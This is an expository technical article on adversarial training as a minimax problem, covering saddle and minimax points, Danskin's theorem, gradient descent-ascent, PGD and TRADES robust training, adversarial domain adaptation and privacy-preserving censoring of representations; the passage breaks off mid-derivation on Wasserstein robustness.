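# Adversarial training as a minimax problem: robust learning, domain adaptation and privacy-preserving representations

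## What a minimax problem is

Adversarial training is a family of machine learning methods in which two software players, usually neural networks or search procedures, compete over a single number. One player adjusts a model to make the number small, while the other changes something the model depends on to make it large. Together they form an optimisation problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside. Examples include robust learning, which trains a classifier on inputs altered to cause mistakes; adversarial domain adaptation, which carries a classifier over from one dataset to another that looks different; and adversarial censoring, which removes a sensitive attribute such as a person's sex from data while keeping the data useful. Hamm and Noh (2018), in *K-Beam Minimax*, list all three as minimax problems, along with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce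 realistic synthetic data.

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some data with its current parameters. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

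A minimax problem adds a second set of numbers, v, to the first set, u:

min over u of max over v of f(u, v)

In this notation, the outer player chooses u first, and the inner player then chooses a v that makes f as large as possible. The outer player therefore does best to choose the u for which this maximum is smallest. After training, u is kept and v is usually no longer needed.

Two definitions follow from this. The value function is the worst case that the outer player faces after choosing u:

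φ(u) = max over v of f(u, v)

A best response to u is any v that attains this maximum. There may be one, several or infinitely many. In terms of the value function φ, the game is an ordinary minimisation problem of finding the u that makes φ(u) smallest. For a neural network, however, nobody can write φ as a formula, and finding its value at even a single u means solving a maximisation problem.

### Minimax points and saddle points

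A minimax point is a pair (u, v) in which u minimises the value function and v is a best response to u. A saddle point is a pair (u, v) at which neither player gains by changing only its own choice. In a game like this one, where one player's loss is the other's gain, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory.

At a saddle point, the outer player compares its u with the alternatives against a fixed v, whereas at a minimax point it assumes the opponent will reply afresh to each choice. The saddle condition is stronger. Suppose (u₀, v₀) is a saddle point. For any other u, φ(u) ≥ f(u, v₀), because the best reply to u is at least as good for the inner player as v₀. Also, f(u, v₀) ≥ f(u₀, v₀), because the outer player cannot gain by changing u₀ while v₀ stays fixed. Since f(u₀, v₀) = φ(u₀), u₀ minimises φ, so every saddle point is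 also a minimax point. The converse fails, as an example below shows.

Much of the machine learning literature treats minimax points and saddle points as interchangeable. Hamm and Noh call this a mistake, since a saddle point that holds only among nearby choices is an equilibrium but need not be the worst-case solution. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, trace the confusion to Nash equilibrium, which was invented for games where both sides move at once without seeing each other's choice. In robust learning, the classifier is chosen first, and the attacker then chooses an attack with full knowledge of it. The goal is therefore to find a minimax point, and a saddle point is helpful if one exists but not required.

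John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, for a large class of games, it makes no difference who moves first. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the inner player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the players must commit to a single side in turn, whoever moves second always wins. If each commits only to a probability of showing heads, either player can guarantee an average payoff of 0 by choosing one half, so the game has the value 0 in both orders. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) gives the general statement that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite table of payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in such probabilities, and that the min-max and the max-min are equal.

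Later versions of the theorem, including one that Maurice Sion published in 1958, do not require a table. A saddle point exists, and the order of play does not affect the value, if f is continuous, convex in u and concave in v, and the players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. A convex function is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A concave function is the same thing upside down.

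Moving second never hurts, so min-max is always at least as large as max-min. Conditions like von Neumann's guarantee that the two are equal, but without them they can differ. Suppose the outer player picks u to minimize f(u, v) = (u − v)² and the inner player picks v to maximize it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If the outer player goes first, its best choice is 1/2, the inner player then picks 0 or 1, and f is 1/4. If the inner player goes first, the outer player picks the same number and f is 0. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires f to be concave in v, and this f is convex in v.

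Neural networks break those conditions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so two different parameter settings have the same loss. If the loss were convex, the setting halfway between them would do at least as well. But the two units are identical at that midpoint, so the network effectively has one fewer unit and its loss is usually higher. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes robust learning as a non-convex outer minimisation with a non-concave inner maximisation. Von Neumann's theorem gives no guarantee for such problems, so their definition must specify who moves first.

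### An example with a minimax point and no saddle point

Hamm and Noh give a function of two ordinary numbers that separates the two ideas:

f(u, v) = −0.5u² + 2uv − v²

Both u and v may take any value. Fix u and look for the inner player's best reply. The slope of f in v is 2u − 2v, which is zero at v = u, and the −v² term makes this the top of a hill. The best response is therefore v = u, and it is unique. Putting it back into f gives the value function:

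φ(u) = −0.5u² + 2u² − u² = 0.5u²

This function has its minimum at u = 0, so (0, 0) is the minimax point and the value of the game is 0.

The point (0, 0) is not a saddle point. With v held at 0, f becomes −0.5u², so the outer player can lower f from 0 to −0.5 by moving from u = 0 to u = 1. No other pair is a saddle point either. For any fixed v, f curves downward in u and has no minimum, so the outer player can always lower it by moving. But if the inner player can reply, they answer u = 1 with v = 1, and f rises to 0.5, which is worse for the outer player than the 0 they would get by staying at u = 0. The order of play matters because an outer player who moves second can push f down without limit.

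The same function can be written as

f(u, v) = 0.5u² − (v − u)²

The first term is the value function. The second, called the inner maximisation error, is the amount by which the inner player falls short when it does not reply with v = u. This form shows why the outer player is safe at the origin even though f is concave in u, because moving away seems to help only while v has not yet adjusted to u.

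The term that couples u to v keeps the outer player at zero. Jin and colleagues use a similar function, −u² + 5uv − v², in which the best response is v = 2.5u and the value function is 5.25u², again with its minimum at zero. Weakening the coupling in the first example from 2uv to uv changes the best response to v = u/2 and the value function to −0.25u². Zero is then the outer player's worst choice, and no minimax point exists, although the curvature of f in u alone and in v alone is unchanged.

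### The gradient of a worst case

To minimise φ by gradient descent, the outer player needs the gradient of φ, which is itself defined by a maximisation over v. The standard tool is a theorem of John Danskin, who wrote *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* (1967). If u has a unique best response, one can compute the gradient of φ at u by solving the inner problem for that response, then differentiating f with respect to u while holding v fixed there. The lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) give the conditions: f is continuous, its gradient in u exists and is continuous, and v comes from a closed and bounded set.

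We can ignore how the best response shifts when u changes because f is at its maximum in v there. A small shift in v leaves f unchanged to first order, so only the direct effect of u remains. In the quadratic example, the gradient of f in u is −u + 2v. At the best response v = u, this equals u, which is the slope of 0.5u².

The example also shows what happens when v is not the best response. At u = 1 and v = 0, the gradient of f in u is −1, while the slope of the value function is +1, so a descent step would move the outer player away from the solution. For positive u, the gradient has the correct sign only when v exceeds u/2, so a rough approximation to the best response is enough to give the correct direction here.

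A different difficulty arises when the inner player has several best responses. Cevher illustrates it with f(u, v) = uv, where v must lie between −1 and 1. The inner player picks v = 1 when u is positive and v = −1 when u is negative, so the value function is φ(u) = |u|, which has a sharp corner at zero. At u = 0 every allowed v is a best response. With v = 1, the gradient of f in u is 1, so the outer player would decrease u to descend, even though u = 0 is already the minimum and any move raises φ. Danskin's theorem in its full form covers this case by showing that the slope of φ in a given direction is the largest of the slopes that the best responses give in that direction, which a single best response may not provide.

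Mądry and colleagues overlooked this point in a well-known paper, which included a corollary stating that any best response with a non-zero gradient gives the outer player a direction of descent. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample in which a step along the supposed descent direction can increase the worst-case loss, however small the step. They also proposed a method that looks for a true descent direction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it gained robustness faster in the early stages of training. But the usual method still did better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and Latorre and colleagues could not explain why. The error therefore matters for what one can prove, but it is much less clear that it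 matters in practice. Mądry and colleagues had acknowledged that their networks are not smooth enough for the theorem and that they solve the inner problem only approximately, yet their training still reduced the adversarial loss steadily.

### Gradient descent-ascent

Solving the inner problem afresh before every outer step is expensive. The usual shortcut gives each player one small step at a time, down the gradient for the outer player and up the gradient for the inner one. Hirofumi Uzawa proposed a gradient method of this kind for saddle points in 1958. It has two forms, which Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, set side by side. Write u′ and v′ for the new values, α and β for the step sizes, and ∇ᵤf and ∇ᵥf for the gradients of f in u and in v. The simultaneous form is

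u′ = u − α ∇ᵤf(u, v)

v′ = v + β ∇ᵥf(u, v)

and the alternating form is

u′ = u − α ∇ᵤf(u, v)

v′ = v + β ∇ᵥf(u′, v)

The two forms differ only by one prime, which means that the inner player responds to the outer player's new position in the alternating form and to its old position in the simultaneous form. If the players must stay inside bounded sets, each step ends by moving the result to the nearest allowed point. Many programs also give the inner player several steps for each outer step, or a larger step size. Jin and colleagues show that these two changes are nearly equivalent when the steps are small.

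Suppose the quadratic example starts at u = 1 and v = 0, with both step sizes at 0.1. The gradient in u is −1 and the gradient in v is 2. The simultaneous rule moves to u = 1.1 and v = 0.2, while the alternating rule moves to u = 1.1 and v = 0.22 because it already uses the new u. Under both rules the outer player moves u away from 0, as expected when v is stale. u keeps growing for four steps, until it is a little above 1.2 and v exceeds u/2. Then u starts to fall, and the pair spirals in to the minimax point, (0, 0). The distance to that point shrinks on average by about 4 per cent a step under the simultaneous rule and 6 per cent under the alternating one. On some other functions, the same rules circle forever or diverge.

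### The three tasks in everyday terms

Lecture notes from MIT show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels as an airliner after noise too faint to see is added. In robust learning, the outer player is the classifier and the inner player searches for such noise, so training teaches the classifier to still label the noisy image as a pig.

A bank might need domain adaptation if it has thousands of labelled cheque scans but wants to read cheques photographed on customers' phones, for which it has no labels. Hamm and Noh ran an experiment on a similar problem, using one collection of plain images of handwritten digits and another of coloured digits over random backgrounds. The inner player guesses which collection an image came from, and the outer player learns a description of the digits that doesn't reveal the collection.

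Censoring hides information about a person. A fitness app might send a server a summary of a phone's movements so that the server can tell walking from cycling, but the way someone walks may also reveal their sex. The inner player is trained to predict the person's sex from the summary. The outer player is trained to produce summaries that still separate walking from cycling but leave that prediction no better than chance.

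## How the three tasks fit one template

Each of the three tasks supplies its own outer player, inner player and function f. In robust learning, the outer player is a classifier with parameters u, and the inner player adds a change δᵢ to each training input xᵢ. No change may exceed the perturbation budget ε, and the correct label yᵢ stays the same. If ℓ is the loss on one example and n is the number of examples, the objective of Mądry and colleagues on a finite training set is

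min over u of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of ℓ(u; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The inner player's v is the whole list of changes δ₁, …, δₙ.

In domain adaptation and censoring, the outer player has two parts. An encoder with parameters e turns an input x into a representation z, which is a list of numbers, and a task head with parameters h predicts the wanted label from z. The inner player is another classifier, with parameters v. It also reads z, but it predicts a label that z is supposed to hide. The objective is

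min over e and h of max over v of T(e, h) − λ A(e, v)

Here T is the average loss of the task head, A is the average loss of the inner player, and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of hiding relative to accuracy. In domain adaptation, the hidden label is the domain (source or target), and the inner player is the discriminator. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced this version. In censoring, the hidden label is a sensitive attribute s, and the inner player is the censoring adversary.

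Because of the minus sign, the inner player maximises f by minimising its own loss A, as any classifier does, while the encoder is trained to make A large. Multiplying A by λ does not change where A is minimised, so λ changes the encoder's objective but not the inner player's best response to a given encoder.

Suppose s is a yes-or-no attribute that splits the data evenly, and both losses are log losses, which are zero for a confident correct prediction and about 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. One encoder has a task loss of 0.30 but leaks s, so the best adversary's loss is 0.20. A second encoder has a task loss of 0.40, and the best adversary's loss is 0.65. The outer player minimizes the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. With λ = 1, this value is 0.10 for the first encoder and −0.25 for the second, so the outer player chooses the second. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.28 and 0.335,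 so it chooses the first.

Papers on censoring differ in which terms they weight. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) puts separate weights on predicting the label, hiding s, and reconstructing x from z. Dropping the reconstruction term and dividing by the weight on prediction gives the formula above. *Minimax Filter* (Hamm, 2016) puts a weight ρ only on the task, so ρ is 1/λ and a larger ρ means less privacy.

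Without the task loss, an encoder could hide s perfectly by outputting the same z for every input, but that z would be useless. Hamm also considers the case in which the wanted label and the hidden label are the same. The value function is then (1 − λ) times the smallest loss that any classifier can reach on that label, so the encoder preserves as much information about the label as it can if λ is below 1 and removes as much as it can if λ is above 1.

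### The exchange of roles

In robust learning, the inner player alters the data and the outer player classifies it, while in censoring these roles are swapped. Hamm and Mehra (2017) pointed out this swap in *Machine vs Machine* and called the two problems "two sides of the same coin".

The connection is closer than a resemblance. Let L(p, c) be the loss of a classifier c on data that p has altered. Someone who wants a robust classifier solves

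min over c of max over p of L(p, c)

Someone who wants only to defeat a snooping classifier solves min over p of max over c of −L(p, c), which has the same solutions as

max over p of min over c of L(p, c)

Robust learning and privacy preservation optimize the same quantity, but the players move in opposite orders. The defender moves first in both tasks, and it is the classifier in robust learning and the filter in privacy preservation. Hamm and Mehra justify this order by noting that the defence is often public, so an attacker can study a released classifier or privacy filter before acting. Because moving second is never a disadvantage, the classifier does at least as well in the privacy order as in the robust one.

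Hamm and Mehra also computed attacks for the reversed order, in which the attacker commits first and the classifier adapts. They considered this order unrealistic for attacks on classifiers, because a defender rarely knows the attack in advance, but it is the normal order in privacy.

The symmetry is not exact, because the player who alters the data faces different constraints. In robust learning, the budget ε limits the perturbation so that an image of a pig still looks like a pig. The encoder in the other two tasks has no such budget and may discard nearly everything in x, as long as the task head can still make accurate predictions.

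### Domain adaptation as censoring of the domain

Putting the domain in place of the sensitive attribute turns censoring into domain adaptation. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, treat privacy, fairness and domain adaptation as cases of one problem, in which the hidden variable is either a protected attribute or the index of the domain. They also show what the two classifiers contribute when each is as good as possible. With log loss and no limit on the form of the classifiers, the smallest task loss is the conditional entropy H(y | z), the uncertainty about the wanted label y that remains after seeing z. The smallest adversary loss is H(s | z), the same quantity for the hidden label. For a given encoder, the objective therefore comes down to

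H(y | z) − λ H(s | z)

and the encoder's job is to make z informative about y and uninformative about s, whatever s stands for.

In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues applied Ganin and Lempitsky's domain adaptation architecture to privacy. They replaced the two domains with many personal identities, so that the encoder hid who had produced the data.

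Even after the substitution, the two tasks differ in practice because censoring normally has task labels for every group, whereas domain adaptation has them only for the source domain. In domain adaptation, T is therefore an average over source examples alone, while A covers both domains. The objective doesn't directly measure whether the task head is accurate on the target domain, where the model must work.

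### What differs between the games

| | Robust learning | Domain adaptation | Censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer player controls | Classifier | Encoder and task head | Encoder and task head |
| Inner player controls | A change to each input, within ε | Discriminator | Censoring adversary |
| What stays fixed | Original inputs, correct labels, ε | Inputs, domain labels, source task labels, λ | Inputs, sensitive attribute, task labels, λ |
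| Does the inner problem split by example? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the inner player persist between steps? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a cooperating task head? | No separate one; the classifier does the task | Yes, trained on source labels | Yes, or a decoder that reconstructs the input |

In robust learning, the problem splits by example because the maximum is inside the sum, and the worst change to one image does not depend on any other image. A program can treat a batch of 100 images as 100 separate searches, each over the pixels of one image. In domain adaptation and privacy-preserving representation learning, the same v applies to every example, so the maximum is outside the average. Each batch then gives only a noisy estimate of the direction in which to update v, and approaching a best response takes many batches.

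This property comes from the usual choice of inner player, not from robust learning itself. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies universal perturbations, where one δ must fool a classifier on several images at once, so the problem does not split into a separate one for each image. Hamm and Mehra trained an attack network, which computes a change for any image in a single pass. Its parameters are shared across images and persist between steps, so the game has the same structure as censoring.

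In principle, an attack network can do no more damage than the best separate search for each input, because those searches could find the same changes. But quick searches can do much less damage than the best ones. Hamm and Mehra trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to resist an attack that takes one gradient step per image. Its error rate was 2.5 per cent under that attack and 49.8 per cent under an attack network with the same budget.

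How out of date the inner player can be depends on whether its solution is kept between outer steps. Robust training usually discards each δ and searches again when the same image comes round, so the inner maximisation error depends on how good the search is, not on how far u has moved since the last one. A discriminator keeps its parameters v, which saves much computation because v starts close to its previous best response, but this relies on the encoder moving slowly. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, state the same condition for their generator and discriminator, which they trained with one discriminator step per generator step. If the outer player moves too fast, v falls out of date and the outer gradient can point the wrong way, as it did at u = 1 and v = 0 in the quadratic example.

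A stale adversary also lets the encoder push f down indefinitely by making a fixed v confidently wrong, because log loss has no upper limit and −λA therefore has no lower limit. Feutry and colleagues attribute very large gradients to this. The gain disappears once v adjusts, because an adversary can always limit its loss by guessing. Robust learning doesn't have this problem, since its objective is an ordinary classification loss and log loss cannot fall below zero.

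The task head adds a conflict within the outer player, because the task head's gradient and the adversary's may pull the encoder in opposite directions. Somebody has to choose λ to weight them. A robust classifier has only one loss to reduce, and the corresponding choice is the size of ε. *Preserving Privacy of Continuous High-dimensional Data with Minimax Filters* (Hamm, 2015) describes censoring as a game between three parties: people who filter their data, a cooperative analyst who learns the task from it, and an adversary who tries to identify them. The mathematics needs only two sides, because the analyst minimises T and the encoder is also trained to keep T small, so the two minimisations merge into one.

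### How the common form came to light

These ideas predate the deep learning papers. Mądry and colleagues trace the robust objective to the statistician Abraham Wald. Edwards and Storkey trace adversarial representations to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed learning a code in which no element can be predicted from the others.

Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, are a fourth instance of the template, but without a task loss. A generator turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator classifies each sample as real or generated. No task loss is needed because the real data stay fixed, so the discriminator could easily distinguish them from the output of a generator that always produced the same sample.

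Within months, Ganin and Lempitsky noted that, although their goal was different, they measured the gap between two sets of features much as Goodfellow and colleagues measured the gap between real and synthetic data. Hamm's 2015 paper came from privacy research, where earlier methods mostly generalised database entries or added noise. Later that year, Edwards and Storkey drew directly on domain adaptation. They noted that the values of a sensitive variable can be thought of as domains, but left exploring the connection for another paper.

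Hamm and Mehra's exchange of roles added robust learning to the group. In 2018, Hamm and Noh listed all four problems together. They hoped that a better solver would help with all of them, and proposed one that tracks several candidate replies at once. Their practical tests covered generative adversarial networks and domain adaptation but not robust learning or censoring, so the results showed less transfer between the tasks than the list might suggest.

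Researchers who design solvers now use these games as standard examples. *Randomized Quasi-Gauss--Newton Methods for Solving General Nonlinear Equations* (2026) includes a very small censoring game as a test problem. The representation is a single number, the classifier's score, and the adversary uses a single parameter to predict the protected attribute from that score.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) also puts adversarial attacks and domain-invariant representations in one framework, but it proves separate results for games over network weights and games over the inputs to fixed networks. Robust training combines the two, minimizing the loss over weights in the outer problem and maximizing it over inputs in the inner problem.

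### What the opponent stands for

The three tasks share a formula but differ in who, if anyone, the inner player represents. In robust learning, it represents a real attacker who may alter inputs after the classifier is in use, so the worst case is the quantity of interest. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can fool the network. This guarantee does not cover changes larger than ε, which a real attacker may make.

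In domain adaptation, the discriminator estimates how far apart the source and target features are; it does not represent an attacker. Ganin and Lempitsky needed this distance, which is hard to compute directly when z has many dimensions and keeps changing during training. The loss of a well-trained discriminator gives an estimate of it. A difference between the domains that the discriminator fails to detect matters only if it leads the task head to make more mistakes on the target. Even if the discriminator cannot tell the domains apart at all, adaptation has not succeeded if target accuracy stays low.

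A censoring adversary stands in for a hypothetical snooper who will receive z later and can use any model. Hamm therefore limits his guarantee to a chosen family of classifiers and to average performance, and adds that filtered data may become unsafe if people's ideas of what is sensitive change. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) similarly notes that an encoder trained against a weak opponent may still leak information to a strong one. The natural test is to freeze the encoder and then train a new classifier on z as the attacker.

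Even within censoring, what the adversary represents depends on the application. A lender who uses a censored representation to make fair decisions may not want to recover an applicant's sex. The concern is that approval rates will differ between men and women. Edwards and Storkey prove that if the lender's classifier belongs to the adversary's family, this difference cannot exceed the one that the family's best adversary could produce. The adversary is therefore again a measuring device, here for how unequal the lender's decisions can be.

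## Robust learning: training on worst-case inputs

For a linear classifier, the inner player's best response has a simple formula. The classifier multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds the results to get a score w·x, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If y is the correct label, y(w·x) is the margin. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive, and a larger positive margin means the score is further from changing sign.

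Suppose the inner player may change each coordinate of x by at most ε. Changing coordinate j by δⱼ changes the score by wⱼδⱼ, so the most harmful choice moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. Coordinate j then takes ε|wⱼ| off the margin regardless of the other coordinates, which gives

min over δ of y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) − ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Take w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The clean margin is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The inner player lowers the first coordinate to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.3, which reduces the margin by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, to 0.5. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), rises from 0.371 to 0.474. The prediction stays correct until ε reaches 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

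An image has far more than two coordinates, and the sum has a term for each. If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and ε is 0.1, two coordinates can shift the score by only 0.02, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can shift it by 7.84. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this build-up of tiny changes is the main reason classifiers so easily misclassify slightly altered inputs. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on clean digits and 99 per cent when each pixel could change by 0.25.

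Because the worst case has a formula, a program can train a robust linear classifier without running an inner player. It minimises the logistic loss with ε Σⱼ |wⱼ| subtracted from each margin. This resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the absolute weights to the loss. But the robust penalty sits inside the loss, so unlike the L1 penalty, it fades once the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty with a coefficient a hundred times smaller was too strong, and left the network with an error rate above 5 per cent on its training data.

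### From one gradient step to many

The loss of a neural network is not linear in x, but a straight-line approximation may be good enough over a small region. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the gradient of the loss in x as if it came from a linear model:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓℓ(u; x, y))

The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient computation, and for the linear classifier above it gives the exact best response.

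With ε = 0.25, the method made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a similar network on an equal mix of clean and altered digits, generating new alterations as the network changed. Its error rate under the attack fell to 17.9 per cent. Training on digits with random noise of the same size added hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for two types of noise. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out in the score instead of adding up as changes that follow the gradient do.

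Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single large step with several small ones and looks at the gradient again after each. The inner player

1. starts from a random δ within the budget;
2. adds α sign(∇ₓℓ(u; x + δ, y)), where α is a step size smaller than ε;
3. projects δ back into the budget, by resetting any coordinate above ε to ε and any below −ε to −ε;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

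Despite its name, the method increases the loss, because it descends the negative of the loss. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2. If a pixel's change starts at +3 and its gradient stays positive, the change goes to +5, +7 and then +8, where the projection stops it. If the gradient changes sign because other pixels have changed, the pixel's change can reverse direction, which is impossible with one step.

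Mądry and colleagues compared the two methods by training the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with ε = 8. The table gives its test accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Clean images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| One-step attacks | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD attacks | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on one-step attacks was more accurate on those attacks than on clean images, but it had no resistance to PGD. It had learned to recognise the perturbations produced by a weak inner maximiser. Of the three networks, only the one trained on PGD attacks had substantial accuracy on clean images, one-step attacks and PGD attacks.

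### The training loop

The full method puts the PGD search inside ordinary training. At each outer step, the program

1. draws a batch of labelled images;
2. runs PGD on each image to find a change δᵢ that raises the loss of the current network;
3. computes the gradient of the average loss at the altered images in u, holding every δᵢ fixed;
4. moves u a small step down this gradient and discards the changes.

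Danskin's theorem justifies holding δᵢ fixed in step 3. In the linear example, at w = (2, −1), the altered input is (0.4, 0.3) and the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3). A descent step of size 1 gives w = (2.15, −0.89). Recomputing the worst-case perturbation at these weights gives a margin of 0.594 and a loss of 0.439, down from 0.474. A step computed from the clean input would also have moved the second weight toward zero, but by about half as much.

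For a network, PGD may stop at a change that is not the worst, and then the theorem no longer applies. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which the gradient at the wrong point is zero, so the outer player cannot move even though it has not reached a minimum. Mądry and colleagues offered a weaker argument for their method. A local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so the outer step makes progress against an inner player confined to that region. If the change fools the network, the step at least reduces the loss on that attack.

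Latorre and colleagues designed their method for cases where several changes are equally bad, and it uses more than one of them at each outer step. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it for language tasks, the method collects a finite number of adversarial examples, computes the gradient at each, and searches for the weighted combination of these gradients that gives the steepest true descent.

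### The evidence that PGD finds strong attacks

Nothing guarantees that PGD comes close to the worst case. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks with rectified linear units, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, until the loss stopped rising. For a given image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

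The searches ended at different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. Robust training seemed feasible because many different attacks were about equally good and training could use any of them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist every attack that relies on gradients alone. They acknowledged that much worse changes might exist in isolated places where gradient methods would rarely find them.

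Their results show that the differences between these "similar" losses still matter when measuring robustness. On MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, their robust network reached 98.8 per cent clean accuracy. It scored 93.2 per cent against 40 steps of PGD from one start, 90.4 per cent against 20 starts, and 89.3 per cent against 20 starts of 100 steps each. A single search is reasonable for training, which repeats it on every pass, but it overstates the finished network's accuracy under attack.

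Robustness also required a larger network. Small networks that could learn to classify clean MNIST digits learned nothing useful when trained against PGD, and gave the same answer for every digit. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4 to 87.3 per cent, but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7 to 45.8 per cent. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory", and much of the later research has tried to improve accuracy under attack.

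### TRADES

The loop above trains only on altered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts that a designer can weight separately. An attack within the budget succeeds either because the classifier was already wrong on the clean image, or because it was right but the image lies so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change can push it across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

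min over u of (1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(u; xᵢ, yᵢ) + β max over δᵢ of D(p(xᵢ), p(xᵢ + δᵢ)) ]

p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the possible labels, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. Implementations usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are equal. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the altered one, and a single wrong label takes the rest, the first term is 0.11 and D is 0.23. With β = 6, the second term contributes 1.36, so the outer player can reduce the loss most by making the two predictions agree.

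The inner player in this game tries to change the prediction, regardless of the correct label. PGD therefore cannot start from the clean image, where D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so TRADES adds a little random noise first. The second term also needs no labels, so it applies to unlabelled images too. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with unlabelled images and uses an ordinary network's predictions in place of the missing labels.

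Zhang and colleagues varied β in TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a medium-sized network. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5 to 44.7 to 50.6 per cent, but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3 to 87.0 to 81.7 per cent. A larger network with β = 6 reached 56.6 per cent under attack and 84.9 per cent on clean images. In the same test, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 47.0 per cent under attack and 87.3 per cent on clean images. With β = 1, the larger TRADES network beat it on both measures, scoring 49.1 and 88.6 per cent.

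Many later variants keep the training loop but change what the attacked prediction should match. Some set this target using an inverse adversarial example, an input changed within the same budget to lower the loss and make the network more confident of the correct label. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that this confidence often comes from the background rather than the object. Because the background is useful evidence for some classes, they train a small model to estimate whether it helps or misleads in each image, and correct the target accordingly. They report better clean and robust accuracy than comparable methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

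### A budget for the whole dataset

Sinha and colleagues changed the inner player's budget instead. In their version the inner player may alter the whole distribution of the data, P₀, into another distribution P, as long as the two are close:

min over u of max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of the average loss under P

W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other. They mostly set the cost of moving an input from x to x′ at the squared distance between them. The inner player can then use much of its budget on a few images near the decision boundary and leave the others unchanged, whereas the usual game sets the same limit on the change to each image.

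A shared budget would tie all the images together in one large problem. To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues drop the limit ρ and charge the inner player a price γ for each unit of cost:

min over u of (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ of [ ℓ(u; x′, yᵢ) − γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖² ]

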